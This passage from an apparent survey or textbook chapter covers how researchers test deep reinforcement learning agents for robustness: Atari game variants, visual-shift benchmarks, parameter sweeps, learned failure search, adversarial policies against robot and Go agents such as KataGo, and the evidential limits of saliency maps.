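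The agents included DQN, three related algorithms, PPO, and IMPALA, which used a more complex network. All had trained for 200 million frames on the original games with sticky actions. The table gives interquartile means for two of these agents, along with results for people.

| Variant | DQN, original → variant | IMPALA, original → variant | People, original → variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
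| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| River Raid, firing restricted | 14,030 → 757 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

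To compare games with different scoring, the study calculates a relative change:

change = [(V − R_V) − (O − R_O)] / |O − R_O|

O and V are the player's scores in the original and the variant, and R_O and R_V are the scores of random play in each. Random play in Pong scores −20.6 in both versions, so DQN fell from 39.6 points above random to 5.6, a change of −86%, while people rose from 5.4 to 8.4, a change of +55%.

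IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of 15 variants, each from a different game, and the other algorithms generally lost more. Some of the losses followed purely visual changes. When the colours in River Raid changed, DQN's score fell from 14,030 to 439, below the 1,476 from random play.

However, the agents did not always fail. IMPALA's score fell only slightly in Pong and not at all in Freeway. In StarGunner, a shooting game, freezing the flying enemies made the game easier, and DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 and IMPALA's from about 167,000 to 878,000. The study's claim that agents "systematically" fail on simpler versions is therefore too strong, although failure was much more common than success.

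IMPALA's overall average on the variants also stayed above the human reference. But the reference scores come from the original games, so this doesn't show that IMPALA would beat a person on the variants. In Frostbite with still ice blocks, IMPALA scored 0, while ordinary volunteers averaged 7,540.

### How people coped

To check that the variants were easier, the researchers recruited people online, mostly without selecting for gaming skill. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played one variant for 15 minutes. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the analysis included 128 (given elsewhere in the paper as 134), or only eight or nine per game.

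Participants' average scores rose sharply in 11 of the 15 games and noticeably in two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze is different. The researchers suggest that participants may have tired or may have overfitted to the first maze by memorising safe routes through it.

Three features of the experiment exaggerate the striking contrast between people and the agents. Everyone played the variant last, so part of their improvement could be practice. People could also keep learning throughout those 15 minutes, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. Finally, people had instructions, and the example page for Freeway explains the aim and the controls and even states that all the cars have stopped.

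DQN also started from a much higher score in Pong than people did, 19 against −15.2, so it had almost no room to improve, while they had plenty. On the variant, people averaged −12.2 and DQN averaged −15, with overlapping confidence intervals. DQN had therefore lost its large advantage over people but was not much worse than them.

Some of the human gains also reflect a change in the scoring. In the Asterix variant, the player controls a different character, and people's average score rose from 1,358 to 20,384, a gain of about 1,500% by the formula. The score from random play also rose, from 219 to 2,063, so the objects were evidently worth about nine times as many points. After adjusting for that, people's improvement was closer to 70%.

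None of this explains why an agent that nearly always wins at Pong would start losing. The human results support the claim that most of these variants require no new skill, but they are a less reliable measure of how much better people adapt than agents.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If agents fail because they depend on incidental visual details, input that identifies the objects on the screen might help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* also tested agents with this kind of input. Some received simplified images in which masks marked the objects. Others received lists of the objects' positions and sizes, and one kind of these, called SCoBots, chose its actions with decision trees.

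Colour changes had little effect on these agents, as one would expect, because the step that identifies the objects removes most of the colour information. In Boxing with a red player, ordinary PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, while PPO with simple object masks stayed at 96. The masks also helped in Pong, where making the opponent stand still lowered ordinary PPO's score from 18 to −15 but the masked version's only from 19 to 12.

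SCoBots lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still caused large losses for object-based agents. Both mask-based agents whose input kept the screen layout scored 0 in Freeway with stopped cars.

The agents with masks trained for only 40 million frames, while the ordinary PPO agents trained for 200 million. Longer training sometimes made agents more brittle in the Amidar and Freeway experiments, so the shorter training may account for part of the advantage of the agents with masks.

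### Changing only the picture

Modifying an Atari game often changes both how it looks and how it plays. For example, moving the shields in Space Invaders also changes where shots can pass. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) isolates the visual changes with a purpose-built platform game in which a character runs right and jumps over gaps. The tester can change the background, the lighting or the character's appearance separately, while the physics and rewards stay the same.

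Their reasoning can be put precisely. Let ξ stand for the visual settings, and let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that the game displays image o when it is in state s. A policy π that sees only the current image then has the following chance of taking action a in state s:

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) O_ξ(o | s)

The formula averages the policy's response over all the images that the state could produce. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that playing with visual settings ξ gives the same expected return as following π_ξ directly in the underlying game. Suppose an agent at the edge of a gap jumps with probability 0.95 against a black background and 0.30 against a purple one. The gap is the same width in both cases, so any difference in return must come from such differences in behaviour.

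The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings, each differing in one visual parameter. The researchers trained PPO ten times on each pair. This table averages the pairs within each category:

| What changes | Success, training settings | Success, test settings | Loss of distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character's appearance | 76% | 60% | 2% |
| Extra figures on screen | 81% | 56% | 4% |
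| Background | 90% | 42% | 30% |
| Colour of the level's layout | 86% | 32% | 4% |
| Lighting effects | 82% | 16% | 21% |
| Image filters | 83% | 11% | 12% |

A run counts as a success only if the agent travels 490 units, and a near-perfect run covers about 500. Because this threshold is so strict, an agent can keep running in the right direction and still fail to finish, which is how recolouring the layout could reduce the distance by only 4% but the success rate by 54 points. The agent would have looked robust if judged only by distance and almost helpless if judged only by success rate.

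A policy that always presses right and jump, whatever is on the screen, succeeds 59% of the time, although its return is very low because each jump is penalised. With unfamiliar lighting or filters, the trained agents were much less likely to finish than this policy.

Individual pairs of training and test settings are more informative than the averages. An agent trained against a black background lost 92% of its success rate when the background was purple. An agent trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost 19% when the backgrounds were purple, lime and indigo, and one trained on three pictures lost nothing on a fourth. Variety in training evidently taught these agents to disregard the background. Adding extra figures of 27 different kinds did not lower the success rate, but adding seven shapes identical to the character reduced it by 92%. A person shown a single still frame might also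 have trouble with the identical shapes, but the benchmark has no human results for comparison.

These results don't support a general ranking of the categories, because Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, and a reversed colour wheel and a brighter lamp can't be compared on a common scale. They also recorded each run's best test result at any point in training, which makes the test figures somewhat optimistic, as with the choice of checkpoints in the previous section. They tried training with random patches of colour, which helped in seven of the eight hardest pairs but left large gaps.

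### Does a failure reveal a shortcut?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* concludes that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. It argues that the variants are no harder than the originals, so an agent that fails on them must have been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. This assumes that variants that are easy for people are also easy for a network trained on one game.

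People bring a great deal of knowledge to these games, such as that a parked car won't run them over and that a boxer in red shorts is still a boxer. For a network that has only been trained with a white boxer, a red one may be an entirely new kind of input, and nothing in training determined how the network should respond to it. Witty and colleagues found signs of this in Amidar when they compared activity in the network's last layer on altered boards with its activity during training. The agent did worst on the boards that produced activity least like that seen in training. An agent can fail in this way without depending on any particular misleading cue.

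The Freeway results are also hard to explain. M-DQN, a relative of DQN, improved from 34 points to 40 when the cars stopped at the edge of the screen, but scored 0.4 when they stopped at different preset positions. IMPALA did the reverse, scoring 11 in the first variant and 35 in the second. If these agents had relied only on the movement of the traffic, stopping the cars should have hurt them in both variants. Something about the exact arrangement of the cars mattered, but it isn't clear from the scores what it was.

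Other variants remove the agents' main source of points. When Seaquest, a submarine game, had no enemies to shoot, IMPALA's score fell from 951 to 0, while people's scores rose from 2,626 to 12,192, presumably because they rescued divers. The agent may have learned what the original game rewarded most readily. That is a limitation, but a different one from using a false cue to locate a ball.

The case for a shortcut is strongest in Pong, where the researchers suspected a specific cue and removed it. An agent trained on the variant did well, so the task was learnable. Delfosse and colleagues also cite earlier work in which hiding the opponent left agents unable to catch the ball. IMPALA's performance fell only slightly, which suggests that training on Pong doesn't always produce the shortcut. But a motionless opponent and an approaching ball are also an unfamiliar combination, so novelty could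 partly explain why agents did worse.

A more precise test would shift the opponent's paddle a few pixels up or down without changing the ball's path. An agent that tracks the opponent should then misplace its own paddle in the same direction, and by more as the shift grows. An agent that plays worse only because the image is unfamiliar should not show this pattern.

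## How do testers search for the situations in which an agent fails?

Random test levels seldom include the few on which a good agent fails, so testers search for those levels. They vary the physics step by step, train a network to predict which starting conditions are risky, or train an opponent to beat the agent. These searches have found serious failures in agents with excellent average results, including a Go program far stronger than any person. A single failure disproves the claim that an agent always succeeds, but how strong the evidence is that the agent lacks a general strategy depends on how plausible the situation is and whether people would also fail in it.

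### Average and worst case

Suppose an agent always solves 999 of 1,000 levels and always fails the other one. Its average success rate is 99.9%, and a tester who draws 100 levels at random has a 90% chance of missing the one the agent fails. The average is misleading if a single failure would do serious harm, or if someone hostile can choose the level.

Worst-case evaluation asks for the lowest return over a stated set of contexts C:

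W(π, C) = min over c in C of (expected return of π in M_c)

In the example, W is 0. W depends heavily on which contexts the tester includes, since adding one unsolvable level would lower it to 0 for every agent. Testers usually have far too many contexts to try them all, so a search gives only an upper bound on W. If the search finds a context with an expected return of 0.2, W is at most 0.2.

### Sweeps

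In a sweep, the tester freezes a trained agent's weights and changes one environment parameter in steps on either side of its training value. Common choices are friction, mass, sensor noise and the delay between a command and the movement. The agent plays many episodes at each value, and a graph of return against the parameter shows how far it can change before performance collapses.

*Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) reports sweeps on five simulated control tasks. The table gives PPO's returns on Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, after training without any of these disturbances. Each figure is an average over 20 episodes for each of 12 trained policies.

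| Disturbance in the test | None | Scale 0.2 | Scale 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the sensors | 3,720 | 2,520 | 940 |
| Noise in the motor commands | 3,680 | 2,100 | 920 |
| Physics that fluctuates at every step | 3,760 | 3,130 | 2,530 |
| New physics for each episode | 3,730 | 3,230 | 2,460 |

The scales measure different things in different rows, so the table doesn't show that sensor noise is worse than altered physics. Training with noise of scale 0.2 helped against noise in the sensors and motor commands, even when the test noise was twice as strong. For example, it raised the return from 920 to 1,950 under motor noise of scale 0.4. Similar training gave no clear benefit against changes in the physics.

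To compare algorithms, Zhao and colleagues calculated the area under each curve. Among seven versions of PPO, those with higher training returns tended to have smaller areas in 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance. Seven versions is a very small sample, and only three of the 20 correlations would be statistically significant on their own, but the pattern is a good reason not to choose an agent by its training return. The area is a kind of average, so a tester interested in the worst case would look at the lowest point of the curve.

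Changing one parameter at a time can miss failures that occur only when two parameters change together. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies on a 15-by-15 grid of settings, scaling two physical parameters from 0.1 to 4.5 times their normal values. Their training method adjusts the reward function using scores from extra environments, in which neither parameter exceeds three times its normal value. In random test environments within that range, their hopping robot scored 1,674 on average, compared with 622 for one trained only on normal physics. On most tasks, their policies still earned high returns when one parameter exceeded three times its normal value, but returns fell sharply when both did, a drop that varying each parameter separately would have missed.

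However, grids quickly become too large to test as parameters are added. With fifteen values per parameter, two parameters give 225 environments and six give more than 11 million.

### Predicting where an agent will fail

A learned search saves effort by running the agent only where it is likely to fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried this on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. The search chose the shape of the car's track and the humanoid's initial pose. A typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes.

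Failures this rare give a predictor almost nothing to learn from. The researchers got round this by using records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often:

1. During training, they recorded each starting condition, the stage of training, and whether the agent failed.
2. They trained a network on these records to estimate f(x), the probability that the agent fails from starting condition x.
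3. They drew a batch of starting conditions from the usual distribution and ran the final agent from the one with the highest f(x).
4. They repeated the third step with a new batch until the agent failed.

The third step discards easy starts with little computation, because calculating f(x) takes much less than running an episode. The table shows the expected number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each figure is the median for five agents, and the last column is the median of their individual ratios.

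| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Computing time fell by less. For the humanoid, it dropped from 77 hours to about 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starts from which the agent had failed during training. This method needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the typical humanoid agent, but it found none in one agent. That agent had learned to handle all of those starts and still fell from others.

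Because the search favours risky starts, the raw results exaggerate how often the agent fails. A tester can correct for this by weighting each failure by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the normal probability of start x and q(x) is the probability that the tester draws it. A failure from a start drawn 50 times as often as normal therefore counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. With this correction, the search took 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, while random testing took 510,000.

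Better estimates also help testers choose between agents. The researchers compared 50 humanoid policies saved at different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the policies had never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The policy chosen using the weighted method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

This kind of search works only if the final agent fails in ways that resemble its earlier failures, so it could miss a weakness that appeared late in training. The starting situations also came from the usual distribution, so the results concern rare failures in ordinary conditions, not extrapolation to unfamiliar ones.

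### Opponents trained to beat the agent

In a competitive game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment, and a tester can train an opponent to make the agent fail. Once the agent's weights are fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because the agent's responses are part of how the game reacts to the opponent's moves. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn to beat the agent. Researchers call the trained opponent an adversarial policy, or adversary.

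In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries for several contests between simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while another humanoid tries to block it. A normally trained blocker won 47% of games, while the adversary won 86% after less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. The adversary stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

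To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's information about its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but it won 99% against the adversary. The runner had therefore been losing because of what it observed, not because the adversary physically blocked it. Strange behaviour alone was not enough to cause this, since blockers that moved at random or not at all each won less than 1% of games.

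The method was less successful in a sumo game, where a player that falls over loses immediately. The adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One opponent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, a smaller share than normally trained opponents won.

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%. But when they trained a new adversary against this runner, it won at least as often as the first had, by tripping the runner up. This suggests that the extra training had fixed the original confusion but left the runner open to a different attack.

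### The Go program KataGo

The simulated robots played worse than people could, so their weaknesses might have reflected limited skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much harder target, KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

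Wang and colleagues' adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but lost all 1,000 games once the researchers added a rule against premature passing.

A second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo had 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then capturing the whole ring.

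Several results show that the adversary exploited a blind spot rather than playing better Go. Human amateurs could beat the adversary, although KataGo beats professionals. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is a huge advantage.

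Other Go programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have since beaten both programs with the same strategy.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when that version used 4,096 visits.

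In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained adversaries against each repaired program.

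| Repair | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from attack positions, up to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| Practice from attack positions, up to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used some form of the ring attack. Both kinds of extra practice protected the programs against the attacks they had trained on, but an adversary could beat them again by changing the size of the ring or the stones inside it. These changes make little difference to a person. An amateur can defend almost every time by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

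The transformer's result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program only faces opponents that play as it does. The nine-round repair seems to have made the program weaker at ordinary Go, since the unrepaired network won 66% of games against the repaired one.

The computing needed to find attacks is one obstacle to a better repair. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. Faster searches might let developers train against a wider range of attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches directly for game settings that expose a fixed agent's weaknesses, without training an opponent.

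### Certificates

The certificate method of Subramanian and colleagues, which the first section introduced, relies on a learned function h(s, i) that assigns a number to state s in the i-th task of a family. The function should meet four conditions:

- h is never negative in safe states along a demonstration.
- h falls by more than a fixed amount ε at every step of a successful demonstration, until the agent reaches the goal.
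- h is higher at the end of one task than at the start of the next.
- h is negative in every unsafe state.

A path that meets these conditions must succeed. Suppose h starts at 12 and ε is 0.5. Since h can't go below zero before the agent reaches the goal, the agent must reach it within 24 steps. It also can't enter an unsafe state on the way, because h is negative there.

A planner provides the demonstrations, which include collisions as well as successes. For the simulated car, the researchers trained on five tasks and tested on 15, comparing standard algorithms such as PPO with others designed to generalise. They say that a lower percentage of violations correlates strongly with more solved tasks, but give no coefficient.

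Part of this correlation is built into the method. In tasks with an obstacle, every step after a collision counts as a violation, so an agent that crashes early gets a high percentage. Results from the tasks without obstacles are better evidence. The learned function may also be wrong on new tasks. For example, an agent that took a sensible detour could violate the second condition and still reach the goal. Because the tester has to run the agent on the new tasks anyway, counting successes would be enough to rank the algorithms. The method is therefore most useful for finding the steps worth investigating.

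### What a failure proves

One failure in a set of environments refutes the claim that an agent succeeds there every time. But testers may learn little from it about the agent's strategy. For instance, perhaps no policy could keep a hopping robot upright at 4.5 times normal gravity. Training a new agent in those conditions, as researchers did with the modified Atari games, helps to show whether success was possible.

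Testers can also use human performance as a standard. Tseng and colleagues call an agent "human-robust" in a set of environments if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better, intentionally and without hindsight. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person doesn't need to foresee where the agent will go wrong.

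KataGo fails this test, because an amateur who took over in time would capture the group inside the ring. This is strong evidence that KataGo hadn't learned a general rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe. It is still skilled at ordinary games, and players had used it for years, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness. How much the failure matters in practice depends on whom the program will face. The trap may almost never arise by accident, but a hostile opponent can set it deliberately, even without access to KataGo's network.

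When one search finds no failure, a different search may still find one. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, from an earlier starting point, against the program that had gone through nine rounds of repair. With 4,096 visits per move, the program lost only 4% of games to this adversary, and would have looked nearly secure if this had been the only test. Under the same conditions, it lost 59% of games to the adversary in the table.

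## What can saliency maps show about an agent's strategy?

A saliency map is a heat map over the agent's input image that highlights the regions that most affect the network's output. It can suggest which cue an agent relies on, such as the score display in an Atari game, before anyone changes the game. In one experiment, maps showed that agents were choosing their moves from hints at the top of the screen. But a map doesn't show what the network has computed from the highlighted pixels, or what the agent would do if they changed. Researchers have often inferred whole strategies from maps without testing those inferences, and when others ran the tests, the results gave little support. The maps are most useful for deciding which intervention to try next.

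### Four kinds of map

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 32 works that use saliency maps to explain agents' actions. Of these, 15 use attention, 10 use perturbation (including 3 that mask whole objects), and 7 use gradients.

**Gradient maps** measure how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. For an output f and a pixel xᵢ, the saliency is the size of the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. If f is roughly 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ near the current image, the first pixel is 30 times as salient as the second. These maps take little compute, because one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every pixel. But they are often hard to interpret, because the small changes that most affect the output may produce images unlike anything in the game. A variant called Grad-CAM weights each feature map in a convolutional layer by its gradient and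 adds them up.

**Perturbation maps** are made by altering one patch of the image at a time, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. This requires no access to the network's internals, but it takes many runs per image. The result also depends on how the patch is altered. A grey square, for example, removes the patch's contents but adds its own edges and colour, which the network may respond to.

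**Object maps** apply the same idea to whole objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, a program finds the ghosts by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them. It then paints over one ghost with the background colour and records how much the network's predicted return for an action changes. The map is easy to discuss because it refers to ghosts and pellets, but it can't highlight anything the tester didn't list as an object.

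**Attention maps** usually require a network with an attention module, which gives each region of the image a weight and passes on more information from regions with high weights. These weights form the map. However, later layers may make little use of a highly weighted region, so a high weight doesn't prove that the region affected the action.

### Blurring a patch

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known perturbation method for game-playing agents. The method blurs a small patch of the image, which makes the agent less certain about what is there while adding little new information.

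Let I be the current image and A a blurred copy of it. M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point (i, j) and falls smoothly towards 0 further away. The altered image, calculated pixel by pixel, is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 1.0 in the original and 0.2 in the blurred copy, and M is 0.5 there, its new brightness is 0.6. The saliency of the point is

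S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Here u is the list of logits, the scores the network gives the actions before converting them into probabilities. The double bars and the square mean that we square the difference for each action and then add the results.

Suppose a Pong agent has two actions, up and down, and a tester blurs two patches in turn:

| Image | Logit for up | Logit for down | Saliency of the patch |
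|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Ball blurred | 1.0 | 1.4 | ½ (1.0² + 0.4²) = 0.58 |
| Score display blurred | 2.0 | 0.9 | ½ (0² + 0.1²) = 0.005 |

The map would be bright at the ball and dark at the score display. Greydanus and colleagues' agents saw 80-by-80-pixel images. To save time, the researchers calculated saliency only at every fifth pixel in each direction, which still takes about 256 blurred images per frame. They made a second map the same way for the network's estimate of future reward, using half the squared change in that estimate.

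A bright patch may have no effect on the agent's choice. If blurring the score display had instead raised the logits from 2.0 and 1.0 to 3.0 and 2.0, the saliency would be ½ (1² + 1²) = 1, higher than the ball's. But the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, which would still be 1, so the agent would be just as likely to move up.

A dark patch may still contain something the agent uses. The formula blurs only the latest frame, and these agents had memory, so a network that had stored the ball's path might hardly react when the ball was blurred once. Similarly, if two objects carry the same information, blurring either one may have little effect because the other is still visible. In Pong, even if a map highlights the ball, the agent could still be following the opponent's paddle, which moves with the ball.

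### Agents with hints on the screen

The strongest evidence for the method comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew what the maps should show. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The brightness of these pixels showed one group of agents which move an expert agent was most likely to make, while a control group saw random pixels. Both groups learned to imitate the expert, so the first could succeed by using the hints, but the second had to rely on the game itself.

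After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human reference. The researchers couldn't tell the agents with useful hints from the control agents by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The maps of the agents with useful hints highlighted the hint pixels, while those of the control agents highlighted objects in the game.

This shows that a saliency map can expose a shortcut that isn't apparent from ordinary play. But this shortcut was unusually easy to find because it directly indicated the right action and occupied a part of the screen that had no other purpose. A real shortcut may involve an object that also matters to the task, and a bright patch on that object would be much harder to interpret.

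Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether non-experts could use the maps. They showed 31 university students videos of two agents playing Breakout, one that had learned with useful hints and one from the control group. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps added. After each viewing, they said which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Video alone | Video with maps |
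|---|---|---|
| Agent with useful hints | 15 | 8 |
| Control agent | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

With the maps, 21 of the 31 students also identified the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information. Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice without maps, so a second viewing may account for some of the improvement. The students' comments suggest that the maps were the main reason, since many mentioned that the first agent looked mostly at "the green dots". Even with the maps, 13 students didn't choose the control agent.

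Greydanus and colleagues then used the maps to interpret agents whose strategies they didn't know. Their Pong agent beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't return. Before this shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a precise sequence of actions that exploited the game's determinism, and so had overfitted to this opponent. That may be right, but the agent's memory could also explain why the map didn't highlight the ball. Adding sticky actions after training would have tested their interpretation directly.

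Their work on weaker agents shows how a saliency map can suggest something to check. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents kept running into ghosts, and the maps showed little saliency on the ghosts. The researchers therefore looked at the rewards and found that being caught by a ghost carried no direct penalty. It only ended the chance to earn more points, which is a much weaker signal to learn from.

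### Many claims and few tests

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers were using saliency maps. They found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on the maps, in 11 of the 90 papers they considered. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

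Researchers can test what saliency maps suggest about an agent's strategy by changing the game or by running more games. One group suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent went past without eating it. The same group noticed that a Space Invaders agent preferred to shoot from the far left, which helped it clear a triangular formation of ships. When they inverted the triangle, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the ships. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface for air, visualisations suggested that an agent hadn't learned to surface when oxygen was low. Researchers ran more games and found that the agent died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions with enemies.

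Some other claims would be hard to test. One paper reported that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. No experiment could show that this claim is wrong unless the researcher specifies what an agent that misunderstood the diver would do differently.

Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend stating each claim in a fixed form:

{these objects} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {this representation}, resulting in {this behaviour}

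According to the popular explanation of tunnels in Breakout, the salience of the bricks shows that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball towards it. If the agent recognises tunnels in general, it should also respond to a tunnel somewhere else.

The next step is to create such a situation. The blurring used to make a perturbation map isn't suitable, because it produces images that the game could never display. An edit can also change too much. For example, moving the player may alter the relationship that the tester wants to study. Atrey and colleagues aimed for edits that changed the state of the game but kept the relevant concept intact, such as moving a tunnel sideways. They made these edits in Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games with adjustable internal states, and tested agents trained with A2C.

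### Three tests in altered games

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball get behind it and break many bricks quickly. The saliency map of one frame was very bright around a tunnel, which seemed to support the idea that the agent aims at tunnels.

Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without changing its shape. The saliency didn't follow the tunnel consistently, and was weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's distance from it might have explained the difference. To test this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the saliency pattern still wasn't a mirror image of the original.

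The bright patch therefore depended on where the tunnel was on the screen, so it isn't evidence that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they occur. However, the test compared maps and didn't measure where the agent sent the ball. An agent could keep aiming at the moved tunnel even if its map changed. To reject the claim about behaviour, the researchers would have had to count how often the ball reached the tunnel in each position.

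An Atari network might use the score display as a cue. In Amidar, saliency maps highlighted the score throughout the game, often as strongly as the player's character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its position along a familiar route.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals.
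- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The results are averages over 50 samples, each covering the first 1,000 steps of a game. All four changes altered the rewards the agent collected, usually because it died early. Yet the saliency of the score display stayed close to its usual pattern. Changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in saliency, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27 for object maps.

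This result partly supports the maps. They highlighted the score display, and the agent's play did depend on it, although the score has no bearing on which way the player should go. But the maps couldn't show how the agent used the display. Changes that harmed the agent to different degrees produced nearly the same map, so nobody could have predicted the harm from the maps.

In Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed brighter on the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured each enemy's saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured the saliency again.

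With object maps, moving an enemy had practically no effect on its saliency. The correlations for the five enemies were all between −0.06 and 0.04. With perturbation maps, all five enemies tended to be brighter when they were closer in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 and were no longer all negative. Something else that varied during ordinary play, such as the enemies' position on the board, may have produced the original pattern. Someone who watched only ordinary games would have had good reason to infer an effect of distance that mostly disappeared in the experiment.

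These tests show that a plausible explanation based on saliency maps can fail when someone checks it. They cover only one learning algorithm and two games, so they don't measure how often such explanations are wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring hypotheses and can't support an explanation alone.

### Does a map reflect what the network learned?

The tests in Breakout and Amidar concern what people infer from a saliency map, but the map itself may also describe the network poorly. For example, a method that outlined every object on the screen would produce convincing pictures for any agent, even an untrained one.

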